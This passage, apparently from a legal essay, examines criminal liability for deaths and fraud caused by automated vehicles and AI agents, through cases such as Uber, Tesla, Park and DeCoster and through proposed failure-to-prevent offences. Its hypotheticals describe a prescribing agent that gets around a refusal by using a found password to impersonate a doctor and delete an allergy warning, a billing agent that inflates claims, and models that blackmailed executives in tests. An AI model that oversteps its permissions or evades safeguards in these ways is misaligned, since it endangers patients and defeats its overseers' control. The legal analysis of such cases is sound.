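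In a more recent case, Michael Butler's Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 and killed Martha Avila, who was 76. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, which in Texas means recklessly causing a death. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that he told police the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, a more advanced system than Autopilot. He said he had changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". The car reached 73 mph, more than twice the speed limit, and nobody pressed the brake in the last minute.

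Tesla says Butler overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to the floor. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that court documents also describe him overriding it seconds before the crash. If he did, this is largely an ordinary driving case. Criminal liability normally requires a voluntary act, so if he lost consciousness first, prosecutors may have to rely on something he did earlier, such as driving when he knew he was unfit to. He denied having felt ill. *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* (Chen, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator is also investigating the crash.

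### Why the nearest person gets the blame

After all three crashes, prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, while Tesla faced regulators and, in Riad's case, civil suits from the victims' families.

Prosecutors have practical reasons to charge the driver rather than the company. A driver has a personal duty to watch the road, and phone records or a speed reading may be enough to show that he broke it. His conduct alone can satisfy every element of the offence. To charge a company, prosecutors have to trace design decisions that several people made months or years earlier, and show that at least one of those people was reckless or criminally negligent.

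Because Vasquez and Riad both took plea bargains, no jury had to decide whether a person can do what these systems require of an operator. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to react instantly in Vasquez's situation. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber's system sounded its alert only a fifth of a second before the crash. Still, an operator whose attention had merely drifted would have a much stronger defence than Vasquez, who had a television show playing.

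According to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023), experts saw the charges against Riad as a warning to drivers not to rely on such systems. A warning can persuade people to put their phones away, but it does much less to prevent lapses of attention that nobody chooses. The manufacturer is better placed to prevent those because it can change many cars at once, as Tesla did when its recall updated the software in two million cars.

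An AI agent may act without a human operator, but a company can add one by requiring an employee to approve its actions. Suppose the hospital's prescribing agent sends a pharmacist 400 dose changes to approve in an eight-hour shift. She has 72 seconds for each, if she does nothing else. Nearly all of them are correct, so after a few weeks she approves them with barely a glance. When one kills a patient, the record shows that she approved it. She may have been careless, but a fair investigation would also cover who set her workload and whether that person knew she could not check the changes properly.

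### When nobody could have foreseen the harm

Some legal scholars use the term "negligence failures" for cases in which no one can be blamed under the ordinary tests of negligence. One of their examples is a self-driving car that malfunctions briefly because of a reflection off a rooftop. The owner could hardly have foreseen that, and perhaps neither could the engineers. These cases are close to what Abbott and Sarch call "Hard AI Crime".

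Harm can result from an unpredictable model, but also from a supervisor getting control back too late to act. Small mistakes may also combine to cause a death, such as a mislabelled training image, a programmer's oversight, a hurried inspection and a faulty sensor. Each person might have foreseen that their mistake could cause trouble, but not that it would contribute to a death six months later.

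Uber was arguably negligent in the Tempe crash, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which is common, and relied on a safety operator whom the company rarely checked. Prosecutors' decision not to charge Uber does not show that the company was without fault.

The scholars who use the term recommend compulsory training and a licence for people who use complex AI systems in dangerous settings. A licensed user could not easily claim ignorance of the risks. The scholars also want any law that requires a person to take over from a machine to give that person enough time to do so, with experiments to establish how much time people need.

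The second proposal seems sounder than the first. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, yet she still took her eyes off the road. Training also cannot give a user foresight that the engineers lack, and it could even make the nearest person easier to convict without making anyone safer.

Several countries have tried to settle in advance who is responsible when a self-driving car causes harm. A French law of 2021 exempts the driver from criminal liability for offences that result from the car's driving while an automated system is properly in control, but the driver must respond to a request to take over. The manufacturer can be liable for deaths and injuries during those periods if it was at fault. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also protects the person in the driver's seat while an authorised system is driving. Such rules stop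 prosecutors from blaming the driver by default, but a death will still go unpunished if nobody at the manufacturer was at fault.

Singapore has considered offences that would cover AI and other software. In 2018 a government-appointed committee proposed making it an offence to create a risk to life or safety by rashly or negligently making, altering or using a computer program. A second offence would apply to a person in charge of a program that is likely to injure someone or cause "danger or annoyance to the public". That person would be guilty if they knowingly failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum penalty for each offence would be a year in prison and a fine of $5,000.

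The second offence fits AI agents well because it covers the decision to leave a harmful system running, whoever built it. As drafted, it is too broad, because much software is likely to annoy the public. It is also unclear how likely the harm must be, and whether the person in charge must know about the danger or only know that they are doing nothing.

### The exact act or the kind of harm

Not expecting an AI agent's exact actions is rarely a complete defence for a developer, though a developer can nearly always claim it. Knoller's guilt did not depend on her foreseeing which neighbour her dogs would attack, or in which corridor.

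Under the Model Penal Code, a crime of recklessness requires that the result fall within a risk the defendant knew about, and a crime of negligence requires that it fall within a risk she should have known about. Knowing that something might go wrong is not enough, because that is true of all software. The harm can fall on a different victim. It can also come about in an unexpected way, provided it is the same kind of harm and not "too remote or accidental" for it to be just to hold her responsible.

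Suppose a hospital's medical director knows that its AI agent sometimes doubles the dose of a blood thinner. If the agent kills a patient by doubling a sedative instead, the difference in drug will hardly help her defense. The case is harder if the hospital's computer refuses one of the agent's dose changes, and the agent finds a doctor's password in an old email, logs in as the doctor and forces the change through, deleting an allergy warning in the process. A patient then dies of an allergic reaction. The director expected medication errors, and this was one, but she did not expect the agent to impersonate a doctor.

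The outcome depends on how the lawyers describe the risk. The prosecutor will describe it as the risk that the AI agent would give patients the wrong medicine, and the defence as the risk that it would misread laboratory results. Both descriptions are accurate, and the Code does not say how generally to describe the risk. A jury would probably ask whether people who work with such systems would find the way the death happened bizarre. The answer may change as researchers publish more about what AI agents do.

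### Test results and risk assessments

Once experiments like Gervais and Nay's are well known, a deployer can more easily foresee that an AI agent will get around a refusal, so the death in the password example becomes less remote.

Published tests are more useful for proving negligence than recklessness. For negligence, a jury can find that a reasonable medical director would have read the main safety findings about a system before letting it prescribe. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor must show that the director herself was aware of the risk. A developer's warning that came with the product, and that she signed for, helps show this. A developer that published the finding itself can hardly deny that its staff knew about it.

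How closely a test matches the actual deployment also matters. The Law Commission's example of models that blackmailed executives comes from a simulated company, and a hospital could reasonably doubt that it is very relevant to prescriptions. A test of the model the hospital uses, with the same permissions and similar patient records, would be much stronger evidence.

Good test results can help the defence, but a small test cannot rule out rare errors. If the AI agent made no dangerous errors in 3,000 trial prescriptions, its true error rate could still be about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate might be tolerable in a closely supervised pilot, but a chain that issued 100,000 prescriptions a day could be making about 100 dangerous errors in that time. A director who understood this and expanded the system without further checks could not rely on the clean result in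 their defence for long.

A written risk assessment can help either the prosecution or the defence. It helps to prove that the company was aware of the risk, which is often the hardest part of a recklessness case. It can also show that the company weighed the danger and took precautions, which is evidence that the remaining risk was justified. The company's response to the assessment matters most. If the assessment recommended that a pharmacist check every doubled dose and the director introduced that check, she has a good defence even if a patient dies. If she introduced it and later dropped it to save time, a prosecutor may use the same document to convict her.

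At the time of the Tempe crash, companies did not have to give the federal road safety regulator an assessment of their test cars. The NTSB recommended requiring these assessments and having the regulator check whether each plan included adequate monitoring of the operators. If Uber had been required to explain in writing how a lone operator would stay alert, a prosecutor might have learned who had considered the problem and what they had decided.

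A company's incentive to write a risk assessment depends on the offence. If only recklessness is a crime, a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody put the danger in writing. If negligence is enough, the company is safer with an assessment, because the lack of one is itself evidence of fault.

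## Strict liability, officer liability and failure-to-prevent offences

A hospital that has never audited its billing system benefits when a prosecutor must prove what somebody knew or how carelessly somebody behaved. Legislatures and courts found ways around this problem long before AI. Under strict liability, proof of the forbidden act can be enough for a conviction. The responsible corporate officer doctrine makes managers liable for certain regulatory offences they had the power to prevent, even if they knew nothing about them. A failure-to-prevent offence makes an organisation guilty when someone commits a crime on its behalf, unless it had taken proper precautions.

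### When the act is enough

In 1846 an English court held a tobacco dealer liable for possessing adulterated tobacco, although he had no reason to suspect the adulteration. One of the judges, Baron Parke, reasoned that officers could very seldom prove knowledge, and that requiring them to do so would harm the public more than an occasional injustice to a seller would. American courts soon took the same approach to a tavernkeeper who sold liquor to a habitual drunkard, and then to sellers of adulterated milk.

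The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morissette v. United States* (1952) recounts this history and explains why courts tolerated such "public welfare offenses". These offenses mostly punish neglect. The defendant could usually have avoided the violation with reasonable care, the penalties tend to be small, and a conviction does little damage to the defendant's reputation.

Morissette, by contrast, was charged with stealing government property. He collected scrap iron for part of the year, and in December 1948 he went hunting on a bombing range in Michigan. He failed to get a deer, so to cover his expenses he took three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings and sold them for $84. He did this in broad daylight and told investigators he thought the government had abandoned the casings. The trial judge ruled that this belief was no defence, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction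 because theft had always required a guilty intent, and Congress does not remove that requirement just by failing to mention it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994) extended this presumption to a gun law. Police found an unregistered rifle in Staples's home that somebody had altered to fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under the law. Staples said it had never fired automatically while he owned it. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could fire that way. It had required less proof of knowledge in earlier cases about narcotics and hand grenades, because anyone who handles those should expect strict regulation. But roughly half of American homes contained a gun, so owning one would not alert people to strict regulation in the same way. The Court also took the maximum penalty of ten years in prison as a sign that Congress had not meant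 to convict owners who didn't know what their guns could do.

The Court also noted that wear and tear can turn an ordinary semi-automatic rifle into an automatic one, so that its owner could become a felon without doing anything. An AI system whose behaviour changes after its deployer has tested it raises a similar worry. Software that fills in forms is also at least as common as rifles. If a new statute made it a serious crime to operate an AI system that files false claims, and did not specify a mental state, an American court would very probably read one into it. A statute limited to AI systems built to attack computer networks would be closer to the grenade cases.

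Congress can still create strict liability if it says so clearly. The White House's *Executive Order 14294* (2025) describes strict-liability regulatory offences as "generally disfavored", tells agencies to consider civil enforcement instead, and subjects any new ones to extra review. The order concerns crimes that agencies create by regulation, so it does not limit what Congress can enact. English courts presume fault too. In 1969 the House of Lords quashed the conviction of a teacher whose tenants had smoked cannabis, without her knowledge, in a farmhouse she let to them.

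A strict offence of sending a false medical bill would make the hospital case easy to prove. The prosecutor would only have to compare the claims with the patients' records. But human clerks also pick wrong codes, and the offence would criminalise them and their employers for honest mistakes. If it applied only to AI, it could punish a hospital whose system made fewer mistakes than its clerks had. Slabe thinks strict liability is better suited to narrower regulatory duties, such as reporting on time or completing a required audit before release. A company can control whether it meets a deadline, however unpredictable its AI system is.

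### The president and the warehouse

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company over shipments of adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not reach a verdict on the company.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld a company officer's conviction over shipments that nobody had shown he knew about. They held that the food and drug statute could put the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". They reasoned that such a person at least has a chance to find out what is wrong with the goods, while the public is helpless. The majority refused to define which employees stood in that relation and left the question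 to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy, dissenting, objected that "guilt is personal" and that Congress had not clearly extended the offence to company officers.

The issue arose again at a much larger company, Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to its president, John Park, about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore in late 1971, and some food there was still contaminated the following March. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

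In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions and held that a prosecutor must prove that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. If the officer produces evidence that he was "powerless" to do so, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

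The size of Park's company did not excuse him. The Court remarked that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean. The Philadelphia letter also undermined Park's claim to have delegated sensibly, because mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in Baltimore. Justice Stewart, dissenting, read the majority's standard as negligence, which punishes an officer for poor supervision and not merely for his job title. He agreed with that standard but thought the trial judge had never explained it to the jury.

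### Prison for the egg producers

A $50 fine is a minor penalty, but the food and drug statute also allows up to a year in prison for a first offence. The Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016) concerned Jack DeCoster, who owned an Iowa egg company, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer. In 2010 an estimated 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella after eating contaminated eggs, and officials traced the outbreak to the company. Inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. The company's eggs tested positive for salmonella at about 39 times the national rate.

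The company pleaded guilty to bribing an inspector, among other offences. The DeCosters pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour, as responsible corporate officers. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the trial judge found no evidence that they had. He still sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

On appeal, the DeCosters argued that due process forbids imprisoning people who have done nothing wrong themselves. They cited the Jacksonville licensing case, in which another appeals court had required more than a "responsible relation" before anyone could go to prison. The Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences two to one. It held that they were answering for their own negligent failure to prevent the outbreak, not for what their employees had done. It also considered three months a relatively small penalty and thought a misdemeanour conviction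 did not gravely damage their reputations. The dissenting judge would have required proof of a guilty mind. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The decision only weakly supports imprisoning a manager who had no warning. The trial judge found that the DeCosters had disregarded positive salmonella tests in their barns and knew that employees had bribed and deceived inspectors. He concluded that the case was not about "a mere unaware corporate executive".

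### The responsible officer for an AI system

The doctrine applies mainly in food and drug law, and Congress has also written responsible corporate officers into some environmental statutes. It does not cover AI in general, but it may already reach a few AI developers, because the food and drug statute also bans shipping a misbranded medical device, and some software counts as a device. If the developer of the hospital's prescribing system sold it with false statements about its accuracy, an executive with authority over those statements could be guilty without knowing that they were false. Software that only handles a hospital's billing is generally not a device, so false claims about it would fall outside the statute.

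If Congress extended the doctrine to AI agents, prosecutors would have to ask who had the power to stop the harm. At the hospital, the finance director chose the goal and could have limited what the AI agent was allowed to submit. The head of IT could have switched it off, though perhaps not without permission. The chief executive could have ordered either step. More than one of them could be guilty, since *Park* does not limit responsibility to one officer. A "chief AI officer" who writes policies that other departments are free to ignore would have a good argument that they lacked the power to stop the harm.

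An executive at the developer should not normally be treated as powerless just because nobody knows how to make a model completely reliable. The executive could have delayed the release or restricted what the system could do. Similarly, Park could not personally catch every mouse, but he could stop storing food in an infested building. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, its officers lose the power to correct it afterwards, but they could have chosen not to publish it.

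Earlier warnings would matter as much as they did for Park. A hospital chain president who learns that a billing system has inflated claims at one hospital would struggle to justify leaving the same system unchecked at the others.

### From bribery to fraud

Section 7 of Britain's Bribery Act 2010 makes a company guilty if a person associated with it bribes someone to win business, or a business advantage, for the company. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company, such as an employee, a subsidiary or an outside sales representative. The company can be guilty even if its directors did not know about the bribe. It has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

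The first conviction came in December 2015, more than four years after the offence took effect, when the construction consultancy Sweett Group pleaded guilty over bribes in the United Arab Emirates. In 2018 a jury considered the defence for the first time and rejected it. The defendant, the office refurbisher Skansen Interiors, had reported the bribes itself. It argued that a firm with about 30 staff in one open-plan office did not need elaborate rules. The company no longer had any business or assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

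Section 199 of the UK Parliament's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* applies the same design to fraud. A large organisation is guilty if a person associated with it commits a fraud offence intending to benefit the organisation, directly or indirectly, or certain of its clients. According to a summary by the law firm Kennedys, *The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, an organisation is large if it meets at least two of three thresholds: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet total above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The offence took effect on 1 September 2025 and carries an unlimited fine.

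The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable fraud-prevention procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none. According to the UK government's *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud*, failing to carry out a risk assessment will rarely be reasonable.

Section 199 would help with some of the hospital's false claims. If the hospital is a large private one in England and its billing manager dishonestly lets the overcharging continue after June, her rank does not matter, although it would under the senior-manager rule. Fraud would also be easier to prove against her than in the United States, because under English law a statement can be fraudulent if the person making it knows it *might* be untrue. She must still have acted dishonestly and meant to cause a gain or a loss.

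The failure-to-prevent offence still does not cover the March claims, because an AI agent cannot commit a fraud offence and everyone who set it to work believed its claims were honest. Naming the developer as the associated person does not change this, because the developer did not commit fraud either. Without a fraud by an associated person, no court would examine the hospital's procedures, however poor they were.

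Juries may not test the new defence for some time. Section 199 covers only frauds committed since September 2025, and the tax authority first charged a company under the tax-evasion version of the offence in 2025, about eight years after that version took effect.

### Cars without a guilty driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company can be held responsible for a self-driving car's dangerous manoeuvre even if no human has committed an offence. Before a car can legally drive itself in Britain, the government must authorise it and a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat cannot be guilty of offences such as speeding or careless driving. This immunity ends if the car gives proper notice that the person must take over and they fail to do so in time. The person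 also remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

The company does not become liable for the driver's offences. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, require changes or withdraw the authorisation without having to prove that anybody drove carelessly. The Act's criminal offences for the company are giving the regulator false or misleading information about safety and withholding information that it had to provide. The company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The offence is more serious if death or serious injury results.

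This approach suits harms that begin with a decision made long before the crash. Suppose tests show that a car often fails to detect people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the company leaves this out of its safety file. A prosecutor can prove the basic offence from the test report and the file, without tracing a death through years of design work. But the approach works only where a regulator has asked for the information, and no regulator licenses hospital billing systems, for example. The scheme for cars is also not yet fully in force, and in 2025 the government said it expected it to be so in the second half of 2027.

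### Slabe's offence without a human offender

In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Slabe proposed an American offence modelled on section 199 that would not require any human to have committed a crime. A prosecutor would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold fixed by statute.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system, whether internally or publicly.

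The company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, or materially assisting or encouraging, such harm. The prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone knew or intended anything, or that the conduct would have been a crime if a person had done it.

Suppose the threshold is $1 million, and the hospital's AI agent overcharges insurers by an average of $40 on 50,000 claims, causing $2 million of harm. The March claims count as much as the July claims, because it no longer matters when the billing manager found out. The trial would concentrate on what the hospital did to prevent overcharging. Jurors would hear whether it compared a sample of claims with patients' records before letting the AI agent submit them, and whether anybody asked why income was rising when patient numbers were not. The hospital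 would have a good defence if it had audited its claims every month and suspended the system at the first bad result, but not if it had only instructed the AI agent to obey the law.

As Slabe words it, though, the offence may not cover a hospital that bought its AI agent, because the hospital deployed the system but did not develop it. The developer could count as having done both if it released the system publicly, yet it never saw the patients' records and did not choose the hospital's income target. The wording fits the large AI companies that Slabe mainly has in mind. To cover this case, the statute would have to apply to any company that "developed or deployed" the system and judge each by the precautions it could have taken. The developer would then have to show that it had tested for inflated billing and warned its customers, and the hospital would have to show that it had checked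 its claims.

The offence would also treat AI more harshly than people. If clerks at another hospital overcharged insurers by the same $2 million through honest mistakes, neither they nor the hospital would be guilty of fraud. The difference is partly justified because an AI agent can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anybody notices. A legislature could narrow the offence to conduct that would be criminal if a person did it with the required mental state. But prosecutors would then have to match the AI agent's conduct to the elements of an existing crime, which Slabe wants to spare them.

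### Blame, fines and the burden of proof

Strict liability is the most open to the objection that it punishes the blameless. Slabe accepts this objection for serious crimes and argues that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. The precautions defence mostly removes that problem, but shareholders who had no part in the failure still bear the fine. "Reasonable precautions" is also a stricter standard than criminal negligence, so a company could be convicted for a lapse too ordinary to convict any individual. That is easier to accept for a defendant that cannot go to prison, but the heaviest penalties should probably require a gross failure.

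Courts accepted public-welfare offences partly because a conviction carried little stigma, whereas Slabe wants the public condemnation that damages cannot provide. The name of the offence can ease this tension. "Failure to prevent harm by an AI system" describes carelessness, which is what the trial would have examined. Convicting the hospital of fraud would wrongly suggest that somebody there had planned to cheat.

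Companies may treat fines as a cost of doing business. When Congress tightened the food and drug laws in 1938, a House committee complained that some manufacturers regarded the existing penalties as "substantially a license fee". If false claims bring in $2 million and the chance of conviction is one in ten, the fine must exceed $20 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. Courts can also impose penalties that are harder to budget for. Slabe suggests they could order a company to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision. Officer liability is also harder to budget for, because an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

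The opposite worry is that companies will abandon useful work. Slabe rejects strict liability partly for this reason. Transporting nuclear waste has one narrow purpose, so discouraging some of it does society little harm, but AI has far wider beneficial uses. Slabe thinks a responsible developer "would have little to worry about" if the law included a precautions defence. This seems too optimistic, because there is little settled practice on what counts as reasonable care for an AI agent, and jurors will judge a missing check after the harm has made the need for it look obvious. Official guidance like that for section 199 would help if the government updated it often. Exempting small companies, as section 199 does, would be a poor solution, because a start-up with twenty employees can release an AI agent that does as much damage as a large company's.

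The reversed burden of proof is the hardest feature to defend in an American court. Slabe justifies it on the ground that the company holds the evidence about its own safeguards. But if jurors think it equally likely that the precautions were reasonable or unreasonable, they must convict. Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* as American foundations for the offence, yet *Park* left the final burden with the government. The Supreme Court has let legislatures make defendants prove some defences, so the proposal may well be constitutional. But because Slabe describes the offence as "in substance" one of negligence, defence lawyers could still argue that the prosecutor should have to prove the carelessness that makes the company guilty.

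*Park* offers a compromise in which the company would have to produce evidence of its tests, limits and monitoring, and the prosecutor would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were inadequate. A hospital with no records would have little evidence to show the jury. If a hospital had a plausible safety programme and the evidence was evenly balanced, the jury would have to acquit.

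## Counting the machine's conduct as the company's, or punishing the machine

Slabe's offence would let prosecutors convict a company without finding a guilty mind at all. Other scholars would keep the search for a guilty mind but widen it to take in the software. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three models of liability for a crime that a machine carries out:

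1. **Perpetration via another**: a person uses the machine as an innocent instrument.
2. **Natural and probable consequence**: a person answers for the machine's crime because it was a likely result of what that person did.
3. **Direct liability**: the machine itself is guilty.

### The machine as an innocent instrument

Hallevy's first model extends the innocent-agent rule, in which "agent" means a human go-between. Someone who gets a child or a deceived adult to carry out a crime is guilty of it as the main offender. In 1840 English judges applied the rule to Catherine Michael, who wanted to kill her baby and gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, saying it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael was guilty of murder, although the poison reached the baby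 in a way she hadn't planned.

That last point matters for AI agents, which often reach a goal in ways nobody chose. A manager who tells an AI agent to defraud insurers can't escape liability by showing that the agent picked the billing codes. American prosecutors hardly need this legal model, since the federal accomplice statute already covers anyone who willfully causes a criminal act. International criminal law has a similar category, which Coco lists as perpetration through another person.

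Under the rule, a person can be guilty of a crime carried out through an innocent go-between, but only if that person had the required intent. Michael was guilty because she wanted the baby to die. The hospital's finance director wanted more income but believed the claims were honest. Treating the AI agent as her instrument means she counts as having sent the false claims, but she still lacked the intent needed for fraud.

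Hallevy's second model is based on accomplice law. Many American courts have held that someone who helps with one crime is also guilty of further crimes that were its natural and probable consequence, so a lookout at a burglary may be guilty of an assault on the householder. Similarly, a thief who sends an AI agent to empty one bank account might be liable if it empties others. The rule is controversial even when applied to human accomplices, because someone can be convicted of an intentional crime that he merely ought to have foreseen. The Model Penal Code does not include the rule, and a 2018 California statute abolished it for murder.

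The rule also usually requires that the defendant chose to join an initial crime, and nobody at the hospital did. A court could drop that requirement and apply the rule to anyone who gives an AI agent lawful work, but it would then convict people of fraud when they had only been negligent.

### When an algorithm's conduct is the company's own

Mihailis Diamantis, who would count some stored records as corporate knowledge, proposes a way to hold a company liable without a guilty employee. He separates the act from the state of mind. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) covers only the act. In it, he argues that an algorithm's conduct should count as a company's own when the company has substantial control over the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it.

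He takes both conditions, control and benefit, from *respondeat superior*, which requires that an employee acted within the scope of the job and meant to benefit the company. Control matters because a company that controls a system can prevent the harm, and benefit matters because shareholders who gain from the system can fairly bear the loss when it fails.

Neither control nor benefit is enough alone. A social media company controls its platform completely, so a test based only on control would treat a user's threats on the platform as the company's act. Diamantis cites estimates that Google earns between about $10 and $359 from each user, while the average user values internet search at $17,500. On those figures, users get most of the benefit, so a test based only on benefit would blame them for what the search engine does, which would be absurd.

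Diamantis would measure control by asking whether the company had the power to design the algorithm, modify it, override its decisions or switch it off. No single power is decisive. A company can also hold a power indirectly, for example if it has enough commercial influence to make a supplier change the code. If several companies have enough control over the same algorithm, prosecutors could choose among them.

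Diamantis applies the test to two deaths. Uber designed, monitored and modified its test cars, and could override or stop them, so when one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, that would count as Uber's act. The death of Wanda Holbrook is a harder case. In 2015 a robot at a Michigan car-parts plant entered an area where it wasn't supposed to be and crushed her head. Her employer, Ventra Ionia, plainly benefited from the robot but apparently hadn't designed it, and it is unclear whether the company could have modified or stopped it. If another company had those powers, the act might be that company's. If nobody had them, he would look to the employee who authorised a robot without such safeguards.

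The hospital would probably meet the test. It gave the AI agent its goal, could overrule any billing code or switch the system off, and kept the extra income. The developer is a less clear case. It could change the model, but if it charged a flat fee, it gained nothing from each false claim.

Diamantis admits that the test is vague and expensive to apply. He still prefers it to a fixed rule, such as always blaming the owner, because companies would divide ownership and control on paper to avoid liability under such a rule. The test also depends on there being a company to connect the algorithm to, so it would be little help with software that runs for nobody's benefit and under nobody's control.

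### Reading a state of mind from a pattern

Once the false claims count as the hospital's acts, the prosecutor still has to prove that the hospital knew they were false. *Algorithms Acting Badly* leaves this to other theories, and Diamantis had already offered one. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis, 2020) argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "intend" decisions that their automated systems make. His summary of the idea, *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, proposes that if an algorithm fills an employee's role, the company should be treated as having whatever mental state a court would find if its employees had shown the same pattern of behavior.

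The proposal builds on Diamantis's *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), which would have jurors infer a company's state of mind much as they infer a human defendant's. They would look at the circumstances and the company's other acts, and decide which state of mind most likely accompanied the act in question.

Suppose the hospital's AI agent picks 2,000 wrong codes in a month, and 1,900 of them raise the bill. Careless clerks would be expected to undercharge fairly often too. If a human billing department had produced these figures, and nobody could offer an innocent explanation, a jury might well conclude that it was overcharging on purpose. Diamantis would allow the same conclusion about a hospital that had replaced its clerks with software.

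His main argument for this equal treatment is that if a company can be guilty when its clerks cheat but not when its software does, it has a reason to automate before the software is safe. The theory might also support liability for the March claims, which the billing manager's discovery in June could not. If the AI agent was the same system in March, its later record is evidence of how it chose codes then.

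The weakness is that a pattern of mistakes can be evidence of different things in people and in software. When clerks' mistakes nearly all favour their employer, jurors infer a thought that at least one clerk probably had. With an AI agent, the same figures may show only that training rewarded higher payments. Diamantis would reply that the law already uses a fiction to treat companies as persons, and that this fiction is no stranger. That is reasonable as policy, but the hospital could then be guilty of *knowing* fraud when no one there knew anything, which is a serious label for what may have been poor supervision.

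Slabe objects that a pattern is hard to prove. The hospital's thousands of claims can be counted, but an AI agent may break into a computer or give a fatal dose only once. Even with many incidents, the two sides can argue about which ones belong together. If the 2,000 wrong codes came from one faulty template, the defence will call them a single mistake that the software repeated.

An essay from ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, offers a way around some of these problems. It argues that companies necessarily think by means of their systems, so a court can infer a company's intentions from the system it adopted. On this view, automating a step makes no difference, just as using a food processor for part of a recipe doesn't hide what the cook is making. At the hospital, the "system" would include the income target, the missing audits and any bonuses for managers, as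 well as the AI agent. This approach doesn't require a long series of harms, and it focuses on arrangements that people chose. But a recipe reveals what the cook intends because the cook knows roughly what it will produce, and a goal of "raise billing income" is compatible with both honest and dishonest billing.

*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022), a later proposal, gives the idea a simpler legal form. A company that "employs" an algorithm, meaning one that controls and benefits from it, would be liable for the algorithm's conduct as if the algorithm were a human employee. Prosecutors could then use the existing rules on employees. But liability under those rules depends on what the employee intended or knew, so a court would have to either infer the algorithm's intent or knowledge from its conduct or decide whether software can intend anything.

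### Objective standards and "operational agency"

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should avoid asking what an AI system intends. They would hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI to objective standards. The law could require these people and companies to take reasonable care, make them strictly liable, or presume that they intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions.

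Ayres and Balkin take their examples from civil law. An American politician who sues a newspaper for libel must show that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This rule protects people's freedom to discuss public affairs. Ayres and Balkin argue that a chatbot has no such freedom to protect, so its maker should instead have to show that it made reasonable efforts to prevent false statements, such as installing filters.

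This argument is weaker for crimes. Although the chatbot may have no liberty at stake, the finance director could go to prison. American constitutional law also limits the presumption. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the trial judge had told jurors that "the law presumes" a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. Jurors may infer intent from foreseeable consequences, but a judge can't require them to. For criminal law, Ayres and Balkin's approach therefore leads back to negligence, strict liability and failure-to-prevent offences.

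Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, try to make better use of the machine's behaviour without treating it as a defendant. They would examine three characteristics of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it:

| Characteristic | Stands in for | What an investigator might ask about the hospital's system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | Did it pursue higher payments even when the patient's file pointed to a cheaper code? |
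| Predictive processing | Foresight | Did it estimate what an insurer would pay, or whether one would object, before choosing a code? |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care | Did anything compare the claim with the treatment before it went out? |

Mukherjee and Chang then put the answers into a graph of who and what influenced whom, so that a court can divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. In one of their examples, an AI system receives a harmless request for a market report and creates a team of other AI systems, which copy protected material on a large scale. The graph would trace the copying back through each system to the people who built it, configured it or gave it the task.

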